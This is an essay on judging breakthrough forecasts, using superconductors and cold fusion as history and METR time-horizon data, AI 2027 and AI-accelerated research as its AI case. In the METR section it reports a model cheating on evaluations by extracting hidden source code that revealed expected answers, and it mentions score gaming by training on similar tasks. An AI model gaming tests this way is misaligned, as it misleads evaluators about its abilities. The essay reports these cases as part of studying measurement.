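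Experts at the time made forecasts much closer to the trend. When the record was 21 K, Matthias (1971) argued in *The search for high-temperature superconductors* that 25–30 K was a realistic possibility and called room-temperature superconductivity "pure science fiction".

Another objection came from BCS theory, the standard account of superconductivity, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer. In this theory, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the theory appeared to limit superconductivity to temperatures below about 30 K. Such a limit would have defeated the whole goal, because it would apply to every material that worked this way.

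But the limit was less solid than it looked. In its simplest form, the theory makes the critical temperature proportional to

e^(−1/(*NV*)),

where *N* is the density of electron states available for pairing and *V* is the strength of the attraction. If *NV* rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the temperature roughly triples. This formula holds only for weak attraction, so it couldn't prove that much higher temperatures were possible, but it contains no ceiling at 30 K. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007) recalls that many physicists thought a complete theory *ought* to predict a "sensible" limit of around 30 K. To that extent the ceiling came from the record itself. A reader who rejected the 1985 forecast once for exceeding the trend and again for exceeding the ceiling would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

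There were precursors, but they were weak. Most oxides conduct electricity badly, but *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, the Nobel lecture by Bednorz and Müller (1987), lists several that superconduct. Strontium titanate did so at 0.3 K, or at 1.2 K with enough niobium added, and by 1975 chemists had found two other oxides that reached 13 K. These two had few electrons available for pairing, so according to the theory the attraction between those electrons had to be strong. That was a good reason to search among oxides but a poor reason to expect 77 K, because the best of them had reached only a little over half the existing record.

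Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who worked at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, concluded from the stalled record that people should stop looking in metals and alloys, where there had been no progress for ten years. A strict trend test would have led to a different conclusion. Gwern notes that computers had got past a similar limit when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

The two physicists began in 1983 with oxides of lanthanum and nickel. After two years they had found no sign of superconductivity and had begun to wonder whether the material they wanted existed. They think the project probably survived only because they got better access to measuring equipment. A manager who applied the trend test strictly in 1985 might have ended the project, and evidence that this was a mistake might not have appeared for years.

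### From 35 K to 93 K

In late 1985 Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. The French chemists were interested in using such compounds as catalysts and had measured this one's conductivity only down to −100 °C. Bednorz made his own version and cooled it further in January 1986. Its resistance dropped by half at 11 K, and within two weeks he and Müller had made samples in which the drop began at 35 K. That put the record temperature for superconductivity 26 years ahead of its trend, by AI Impacts' measure.

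Bednorz and Müller published under the cautious title "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System", and readers had good reason to be cautious too, because nobody had been able to reproduce numerous earlier reports of high-temperature superconductivity. Europhysics News (1988) points out that the resistance reached zero only at around 10 K. Some other change in the material might have caused the fall in resistance at 35 K. Bednorz and Müller had partial evidence against this. A stronger current moved the start of the fall to a lower temperature, as it would in a superconductor made of small grains. But they hadn't yet shown that the material expelled a magnetic field, which would have settled the matter.

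Bednorz and Müller's magnetometer was ready in September. They practised on lead, a known superconductor, then tested the oxide and found the magnetic effect. Audiences remained sceptical for a short time. At the end of November, Bednorz and Müller learned from a newspaper that a group at the University of Tokyo had confirmed the result. A letter from C. W. Chu at the University of Houston also supported it. Chu's group had raised the superconducting transition temperature from 35 K to almost 50 K by putting samples under pressure. Bednorz and Müller were approaching 40 K by using strontium instead of barium.

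A forecast in December 1986 that somebody would pass 77 K within a year would still have failed the trend test. Including the new record raised the average rate to only 0.41 K a year, and at that rate the remaining 42 K would have taken about a century. But independent laboratories had reproduced the effect, which removed the main objection. The precursor was also much stronger than in 1985, and the temperature had responded to both pressure and a change of ingredient, so there were obvious things to try next. Early in 1987 researchers replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom, and reached 92 K, or 93 K in AI Impacts' data. This jump equalled 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and Grace includes it in her list of ten large, robust discontinuities.

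The 26-year jump was therefore a precursor of the 140-year one. A reader who treated the 35 K result as an outlier and kept using the old trend would have missed the best available sign of the larger jump.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of the electrodes was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain, and many people hoped for a cheap and almost unlimited source of energy.

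No controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than it consumed, so this claim was also far off the trend, and the trend test can't distinguish it from the superconductor claim.

The objections test can distinguish Fleischmann and Pons's cold fusion claim from a real breakthrough. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, about half the reactions release a neutron, so each watt of heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands a second. They suggested that an unknown nuclear process produced most of the heat, but they had no independent evidence for one and couldn't explain why it gave off so little radiation. They also hadn't published a comparison with ordinary water, an obvious way to check whether fusion had anything to do with the heat.

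Cold fusion had precursors only if the reader counts anything connected with palladium or low temperatures. In 1926 two chemists in Berlin claimed that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, but they soon withdrew the claim. In the 1950s physicists produced fusion at low temperatures with muons, short-lived particles that can pull nuclei close together. Palladium has no comparable effect, and deuterium nuclei inside it are usually farther apart than in a molecule of deuterium gas. Nobody had shown that palladium could bring nuclei close enough to fuse at a useful rate, which was the precursor that mattered.

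Early reports that other laboratories had replicated cold fusion were misleading. In April 1989 groups at Georgia Tech and Texas A&M announced results that seemed to support the claim, so for a few days it had as many confirmations as the superconductor had in December 1986. Georgia Tech withdrew its result almost immediately because heat had affected its neutron detector, and the Texas group later found faults in its heat measurements. Laboratories at Caltech, MIT and Harwell in Britain looked for the effect and did not find it. Other groups that tested the superconductor found the same transition at about the same temperature, and could then raise that temperature.

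In November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy found the evidence unconvincing. It advised against a special research programme but was open to modest funding for careful experiments.

| Forecast and date | Trend test | Objections test | Precursor test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor at 25–30 K, 1971 | Passes | Passes | Passes: 21 K | Right |
| Superconductor above 77 K, 1985 | Fails | Fails: supposed 30 K limit | Weak pass: oxides at 13 K | Right |
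| Superconductor above 77 K, December 1986 | Fails | Passes: other groups confirmed 35 K | Passes: nearly 50 K under pressure | Right |
| Useful energy from cold fusion, late 1989 | Fails | Fails: too few neutrons | Fails | Wrong |

Together, the three tests would probably have led a reader to wrongly reject the 77 K forecast in 1985, then take it seriously by the end of 1986, once there was evidence for it. Similarly, objections to early AI programs were sound until researchers found other methods.

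How much such a delay matters depends on who is using the forecast. A rival physicist could lose the discovery, while an electricity company would have lost little. Matthias had expected even 25–30 K to revolutionise motors and power transmission, but the new materials were brittle ceramics that engineers found hard to make into wire, and no such revolution followed quickly.

### Discoveries that nobody proposed

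In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electrical discharges through a covered glass tube when he noticed a coated screen glowing nearby. He had discovered X-rays, and within about three months doctors were using them to examine broken bones. Physicists had unknowingly produced the rays in similar tubes for years, so a precursor existed, but nobody seems to have forecast a machine that could photograph bones through living flesh.

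A test can reject only what somebody has proposed. A reader who had applied the tests perfectly to every forecast published in 1894 would have made no mistake about X-rays, because nobody had predicted them, but would still have been surprised by their discovery. People who list the great surprises of the past as failures of judgement are therefore confusing the wrongful rejection of a forecast with the absence of one. Even Bednorz and Müller seem to have announced their hopes for oxides only once they had a result.

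The remedy for missing proposals is to collect more of them. The National Research Council judged that existing methods generally can't predict the most extreme outcomes, and urged forecasters to consider unlikely developments, which people usually ignore. It wanted both experts and the public to contribute, because experts may overlook solutions from neighbouring fields. The copper oxide, for example, came to superconductivity research from chemists who were studying catalysts. But a wider search also brings in more bad ideas, which means more forecasts to test and more chances of accepting a false one.

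### What the errors might add up to

Nobody has counted how often the three tests wrongly reject breakthroughs. This table uses invented figures to show the trade-off. Of 1,000 forecasts, 20 describe gradual advances that will happen and 10 describe sudden ones that will happen. The tests pass 80% of the true forecasts of gradual advances, 20% of the true forecasts of sudden ones and 10% of the false forecasts.

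| | All forecasts | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual advances that happen | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Sudden advances that happen | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| False forecasts | 970 | 97 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 885 |
| Share that come true | 3% | 16% | 1.4% |

A forecast that passes these tests is about five times as likely to come true as one picked at random, and a reader who rejects the rest is right more than 98% of the time. But eight of the twelve rejected forecasts that came true were of sudden advances. Correct forecasts of sudden advances make up 1% of all forecasts and 0.9% of the rejected ones, so the tests do little to keep them out of the rejected group.

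Suppose the reader relaxes the tests so that they pass 90% of the gradual advances, 60% of the sudden ones and 30% of the false forecasts. Then 315 forecasts pass, of which 24 are true. The relaxed tests let through six more true forecasts, four of them of sudden advances, and 194 more false ones, or about 32 extra false forecasts for each extra true one. A foundation that can check an idea with a cheap experiment might accept that, but a company that has to build a factory for each forecast it believes could not.

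### Repairs and what they cost

Treating each result as a change in probability, rather than as a pass or a fail, is more selective than relaxing every test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of announcements like the 1986 superconductor and 1989 cold fusion are real, and that a careful laboratory reproduces 90% of real effects but also seems to reproduce 3% of false ones. A successful replication then multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability from 2% to 38%. A second raises it to about 95%. If the first careful attempt fails, the probability drops to about 0.2%. Someone who gave both announcements the same 2% chance at first could therefore come to believe in the superconductor and reject cold fusion.

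The calculation requires readers to estimate numbers nobody has measured, and its precision can hide poor guesses. It also assumes that the laboratories make independent mistakes, but two groups with the same faulty detector provide much less than two replications' worth of evidence. The results of different tests can also overlap, as the trend and the supposed 30 K limit did.

Another fix is to accept an off-trend forecast only if the forecaster can name a mechanism and a precursor. This rule would have rejected cold fusion and accepted the forecast of December 1986. The precursor is the more important requirement, because a clever theorist can usually supply a mechanism. In 1964 the physicist William Little proposed a detailed mechanism, but had no demonstration, for superconductivity in a chain-shaped organic molecule whose side branches would help electrons pair up. According to *Hole-Doped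 Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2015), he concluded that the molecule might superconduct above room temperature. Other physicists extended the idea to thin layers of metal and semiconductor, but experiments in the late 1970s found no clear improvement.

The mechanism doesn't have to be correct, either. Bednorz and Müller expected electrons to couple strongly to distortions in the crystal. This idea led them to copper oxides, but physicists still disagree about what makes those materials superconduct. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* reports that most specialists first assumed the discovery must involve a new mechanism. A better test is whether researchers can use the proposed mechanism to decide where to look and what result would count against it. But this test still rejects a discovery like X-rays, which nobody could explain at first.

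A forecaster can also predict that *some* breakthrough will happen in a field without saying which. If each of 100 separate trends has a 0.1% chance a year of a century-sized jump, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

A reader can reasonably doubt each breakthrough on a list and still expect that some breakthrough, listed or not, will happen. The true figure is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

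A forecast that leaves the route open gives little guidance to someone choosing a project. It can also be impossible to disprove, so it has to specify the field, the size of the jump and the deadline. "Materials science will surprise us" would fit almost any future. A testable version would be "someone will publish a reproducible superconductor above 77 K by 1995, in any material".

### When a missed event would be very costly

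The remaining repair is to lower the standard of evidence when ignoring a true forecast would do great harm. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the forecast event happened. With probability *p*, the precaution is worth taking, on average, if

*pL* > *C*.

In the invented table, a forecast that passes has a 16% chance of coming true, so a precaution is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is more than about six times its cost. Even a rejected forecast can justify a precaution, but only if the loss is more than about 74 times the cost.

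Critics object that this lets in any alarming claim. Someone who wants money for a precaution can always describe a bigger disaster, and if *L* is big enough, even a tiny *p* will justify the spending. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that arguments from unequal harms can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They also warn that the harms of too much precaution are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. For example, badly designed regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

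The best reply is to judge the probability and the stakes separately, because an event's severity is not evidence that it will happen. Isidor Rabi disputed only whether Fermi's 10% chance of a chain reaction was safe to ignore, objecting that 10% wasn't remote if people might die of it. Kahn and Wiener also separated importance from likelihood in 1967. Open Philanthropy notes that they described their second list as "less likely but important possibilities".

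This reply works well for probabilities of 1% or 10%, but less well for extremely small ones. Hardly anyone can tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million, yet the difference changes the value of a precaution a hundredfold. The same rule should also apply to every claim with equally good evidence. If 200 equally speculative disasters each justify a precaution, the budget has to cover all 200, and some of the precautions may conflict. An alarming claim therefore needs some evidence that sets it apart from the many others people could invent.

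### Plans and triggers

For decisions about advanced AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend focusing less on the exact probability of a scenario and more on whether it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to prepare for. They give priority to scenarios that nobody has adequately prepared for, and they favour measures that would be useful in many futures, such as training government staff to evaluate new systems. Most of the money spent on such measures isn't wasted if the alarming forecast turns out wrong.

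This advice depends on what counts as "plausible", but it doesn't include a standard for how much evidence that requires. The three tests can help set one. A forecast that fails the trend test but has a working precursor is more worth planning for than one that fails all three, even if a reader expects neither to come true.

Sarma and colleagues also advise choosing triggers beforehand, which are observable events that would make planners reconsider their assumptions. One of their examples is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. They warn against turning triggers into automatic "trip wires", because people find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance and often disagree about how much it matters once it is crossed. Triggers of the kind they recommend commit planners to reviewing the evidence before deciding what to do.

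An electricity company in 1985 could have chosen "two independent laboratories reproduce superconductivity above 30 K" as its trigger for a review. It would have needed no opinion about copper oxides, and the results from Tokyo and Houston would have set off the review around the end of 1986. The company could then sensibly have paid a few engineers to find out whether anyone could make the material into wire, and waited for proof that it was useful before ordering new cables.

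The right trigger is different when the first demonstration is itself dangerous. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be based on what a system can do and to start before people use it widely. They think policies for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but add that governments need years to set up programmes such as retraining, so some preparation has to begin before the trigger.

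Planners also have to check their triggers often enough. The National Research Council criticised forecasts that people make once and never update, and Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. A committee that reviewed superconductors every September would have found an unconfirmed claim of superconductivity at 35 K in 1986 and a record above 90 K in 1987.

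## Applying the tests to forecasts of AI capability

Many forecasts about AI extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The tests are easier to follow when applied to a single claim of this kind: *by the end of 2027, an AI system will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours)*. This claim is an illustration, not an official forecast, and some people expect far more by that date. It can turn out false because it specifies a date, a measure and a success rate. It is also close to one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest.

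### How METR measures time horizons

The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish much sooner than people do.

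METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score. In one of the shortest, the model picks the shell script out of four files, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes a person 56 minutes, and making a financial testing tool run about thirty times as fast takes eight hours. METR pays people with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates.

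Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person a time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

which is one half when *t* equals *h*. A larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the same model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, as only about 70 minutes. Together these figures imply a β of about 0.6. Extending the curve to 167 hours gives a 17% chance of success on a month-long task, but METR couldn't check that figure, because no task in its collection was longer than 30 hours.

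The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025.

### How fast the horizon has to grow

The horizon has to double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 times to get from 12 hours to 167. The end of 2027 is 694 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so the claim holds only if the doubling time is about 183 days or less.

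METR (2026) recalculated its trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table compares the new fits and the original fit with the claim, starting each from 12 hours.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | 2,700 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | 470 hours |
| Since 2019 (January 2026 fit) | 197 days | February 2028 | 140 hours |
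| Since 2019 (original fit) | 207 days | April 2028 | 120 hours |

The claim passes easily on the two recent fits and misses by two or three months on the two long ones. Even that failure is marginal, because the 95% interval around the original 207 days runs from 166 to 240, which comfortably includes a doubling time of 183 days.

The default is to use the whole record, but a change in how AI companies train their models is a reason to give recent years more weight. They now use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and learns from whether it succeeded, and this changed what was driving the trend. Kwa and colleagues had already found OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, significantly above the long-run line. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so the faster trend may apply only to that kind of work.

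In 2025 Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would be able to do tasks of 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but they said 2027 or even late 2026 was more likely if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. The claim agrees with this faster alternative. At the slower pace, starting from o3's horizon of 121 minutes and doubling every 207 days, the horizon would reach 5.4 hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 61 hours and just included the slower forecast, so this short hindcast doesn't settle which of the two was right.

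### Weak data for long tasks

Because the interval is so wide, the calculation should be repeated from its lower end. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 5.3 hours, the claim requires five doublings, with a doubling time of 139 days. The claim still passes narrowly on the fit since 2023.

METR (2026) describes several other choices that would lower the figure. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, which the model might have seen in training, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 7. Allowing for errors in the human times might cut it by 25% to 40%. The same post reports that in March 2026 METR removed a term that had mistakenly made the fitted curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at the pace since 2023. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, but the doubling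 times in the table don't, so the recent ones are probably a little too short.

A doubling of an AI system's time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that all doublings are equal. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

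This matters because GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so the fits since 2023 and 2024, on which the claim passes, include the years when models crossed the easy stretch. But the pace didn't obviously drop afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was an hour in February 2025. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours 346 days later, the doubling time was 97 days. If it was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 144 days, slightly longer than the 139 days the claim requires from that starting point.

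Other critics focus on how few tasks there are. According to *how to game the metr plot*, only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that leading models passed through in 2025. Since the topics are public, a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR had human times for 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that the confidence intervals reveal a trend over several years but not over a few months.

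METR has warned since May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A claim about 167 hours is about ten times that limit. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cheating attempts.

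| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The claim came true eighteen months early under the last rule, but Sol was no better than Opus 4.6 under the first. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Anyone who wants to act or bet on the claim should therefore specify that cheating counts as failure, that the test must include tasks about a month long, and whether an unreleased model would count.

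METR has since added longer tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In the METR update that this news describes, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also say that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

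### Success half the time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks its graph rests on a flawed premise. He objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and to a standard that a model meets by getting half the tasks right, a success rate that would soon get an employee fired.

METR's researchers largely accept the practical point. METR (2026), a post by a main author of the 2025 paper, says that a 50% horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Retrying could help with only about a third of the tasks close to GPT-5's own horizon, because the model always succeeded at another third and always failed at the rest.

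Marcus's objection affects the level of the trend more than its speed, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. To meet the claim at the 80% standard, the horizon would have to grow from 70 minutes to 167 hours, which is 7.2 doublings, or one every 97 days. Only the trend fitted to data since 2024 is fast enough. If the curve keeps its present shape, a system that just meets the original claim will complete tasks of about 16 hours 80% of the time. The objection therefore doesn't refute the original claim, but it does show that the claim doesn't imply companies could hand over month-long projects by the end of 2027.

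### Running costs

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI agents cost more to run as their horizons grow, so part of the trend may reflect higher spending. Epoch AI disputes how much this matters, since a given level of performance tends to get cheaper quickly once somebody has reached it. Both can be right, because each new record may cost more than the last even as earlier records become cheap to repeat.

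METR has tried to make this comparison directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR used a public contest in which volunteers train a language model as fast as they can. Since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to reduce the time further.

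The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay a person for 22 hours. The contest is hard for any newcomer because people had already improved the starting program many times. METR also calls its figure for human costs very uncertain.

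The illustrative claim sets no limit on cost, so it can be true even if the agents are expensive. A forecast that AI will replace programmers needs such a limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included a cost limit among their ten steps and judged it the least likely of them.

### Real work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses evidence that forecasters lacked until September 2026. OpenAI and later Google published how often their AI systems succeed at real tasks that the companies' researchers give them. Naam calculates that the systems complete four in five tasks when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. His figure for OpenAI is already higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend and the Epoch Capabilities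 Index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code they work on, whereas a company's researchers know theirs well. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Dividing 33 by those figures leaves a two- to sevenfold gap. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and still considers the remaining gap large.

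A constant gap would only delay the real-world trend, by about five doublings. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. Four months is a short record. Researchers may also give their systems harder problems of the same length as the systems improve, but nobody has shown that this is enough to explain the difference.

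The claim looks much less credible for real research tasks. Suppose a month-long 50% horizon again corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 16 hours. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's systems would then have to grow from 16 minutes to 16 hours between the end of October 2026 and the end of 2027. That is almost six doublings in fourteen months, or one every 72 days, which is faster than any of METR's fits. The claim about "software tasks that take a person a month" can therefore pass the trend test for METR's tasks but fail it for the work most people would take it to mean.

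### Whether the benchmark measures the right thing

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people, and mistakes are rarely penalized. He also says that the people METR timed on them were a very small and biased sample.

Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is a fairly good answer, because the critic's view would lead us to expect a plateau on messy tasks, and they found none. But it can't cover the messiest work, because METR's collection contained hardly any. METR has also found that scores drop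 substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

Sarma and colleagues criticise AI forecasting more broadly. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years, and test questions leak into training data. The field has few forecasts whose outcome is known, so nobody can tell how well calibrated the forecasters are. Its most influential forecasting models also get little independent checking. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge these models' assumptions, vary the inputs openly, and compare the predictions with what happens, as other fields do with climate and economic models. They also think forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

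The claim's support comes largely from one organisation's tasks. That doesn't show that the horizon will stop growing, but a second, independent set of long tasks would add more to the claim's credibility than another fit to the same data.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. It came with an influential model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers, which critics examined unusually closely. On a METR-style scale, according to Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take people several months by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027, so the illustrative claim is modest by comparison.

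A pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected in 2025 to an assumption that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. As *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* summarises the critique, the modellers gave no good justification for the 10% and didn't treat it as uncertain. The assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes a time *D*, then all the doublings together, including the first, take

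*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*,

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever its length at the start.

There is reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a system that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks. But it is hard to tell from past data when this will happen or how strong the effect will be. METR's researcher notes that changing only the parameter for this effect in the AI Futures Project's model moves the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

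The illustrative claim depends much less on the parameter. With a constant doubling time *D*, 3.8 doublings take 3.8*D*. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, they take 3.3*D*. If *D* is 183 days, the difference is three months. The further a forecast extends, the more it depends on the assumption about doubling times rather than on the data.

Marcus argued against the scenario by giving each of eight conditions a 5% chance and multiplying them to get a probability of about one in 26 billion. That calculation is correct only if each condition still has a 5% chance once the earlier ones have come true. If each chance were 50%, the result would be 0.4%. A detailed scenario is always unlikely to happen exactly as written, so a tiny probability for it is little evidence of whether AI will advance at roughly that speed.

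The modellers responded to their critics. One revision moved their median date a year and a half later, though it still left a 25% to 40% chance that AI would outperform the best programmers by the end of 2027. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Under the objections test, this is a partial answer. They conceded the point and changed an estimate, but the disclaimer means that readers who had taken the forecast for an extrapolation should treat it as expert judgement and ask how good these experts' judgement has been.

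### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The precursor for month-long tasks is stronger than most precursors in the historical cases, because a system that completes 12-hour tasks half the time is a smaller working version of what the claim describes. The requirements for the next stage are less certain. Most month-long projects involve other people, and METR's collection in early 2026 contained no tasks in which a model had to work with a person over several exchanges. Long projects also contain decisions that nobody can check until much later.

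METR's November update tested some of that judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said these failures didn't surprise him. Judgement could plausibly be what the models lack, though the update tested only a few kinds of task.

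Forecasts of faster progress need another precursor, AI that speeds up AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Even by Anthropic's count, the company had reached only about half that level.

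A share of the work isn't a measure of speed. If AI leads the easiest quarter of the work while people still have to do the slowest part, progress may hardly accelerate. Anthropic has set itself a more direct threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that in August the company didn't believe its models had reached it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI still.)

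METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that extra computing power didn't explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of a twofold speed-up from AI. The central estimates put it slightly short, because if 80% of a twofold speed-up comes from AI, then AI's help alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Given the wide range, the true figure could easily be above or below two.

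Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR admits that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. As with the superconductor in 1986, one careful group's result is good evidence but still needs independent confirmation.

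A twofold speed-up also doesn't show that the process will run away. Suppose each unit of progress in AI helps researchers to make another *r* units. The total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below one. If *r* is 0.5, AI's help doubles the progress and the effect then dies out. If *r* is one or more, the series has no limit, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later estimate doesn't contradict them, because it concerns how fast progress is now and not whether each gain produces an equal one.

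The claim about month-long tasks doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop. It requires a doubling time of 183 days, which is slower than METR's recent trend, so it could still come true if progress slowed considerably. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore makes this forecast somewhat more secure, whereas *AI 2027* depends on that evidence.

### How recent forecasts have done

Enough of the predictions in *AI 2027* have come due for people to start grading it. Its authors estimate that real progress has run at between 65% and 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on when they graded it. The scenario was published 32 months before the end of 2027, so the events it predicts for that date would happen in spring 2028 at 90% of the pace and in spring 2029 at 65%. A projected delay of about four to seventeen months is a respectable result so far for a forecast that one critic called speculative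 fiction, but the most extreme predictions are still to come.

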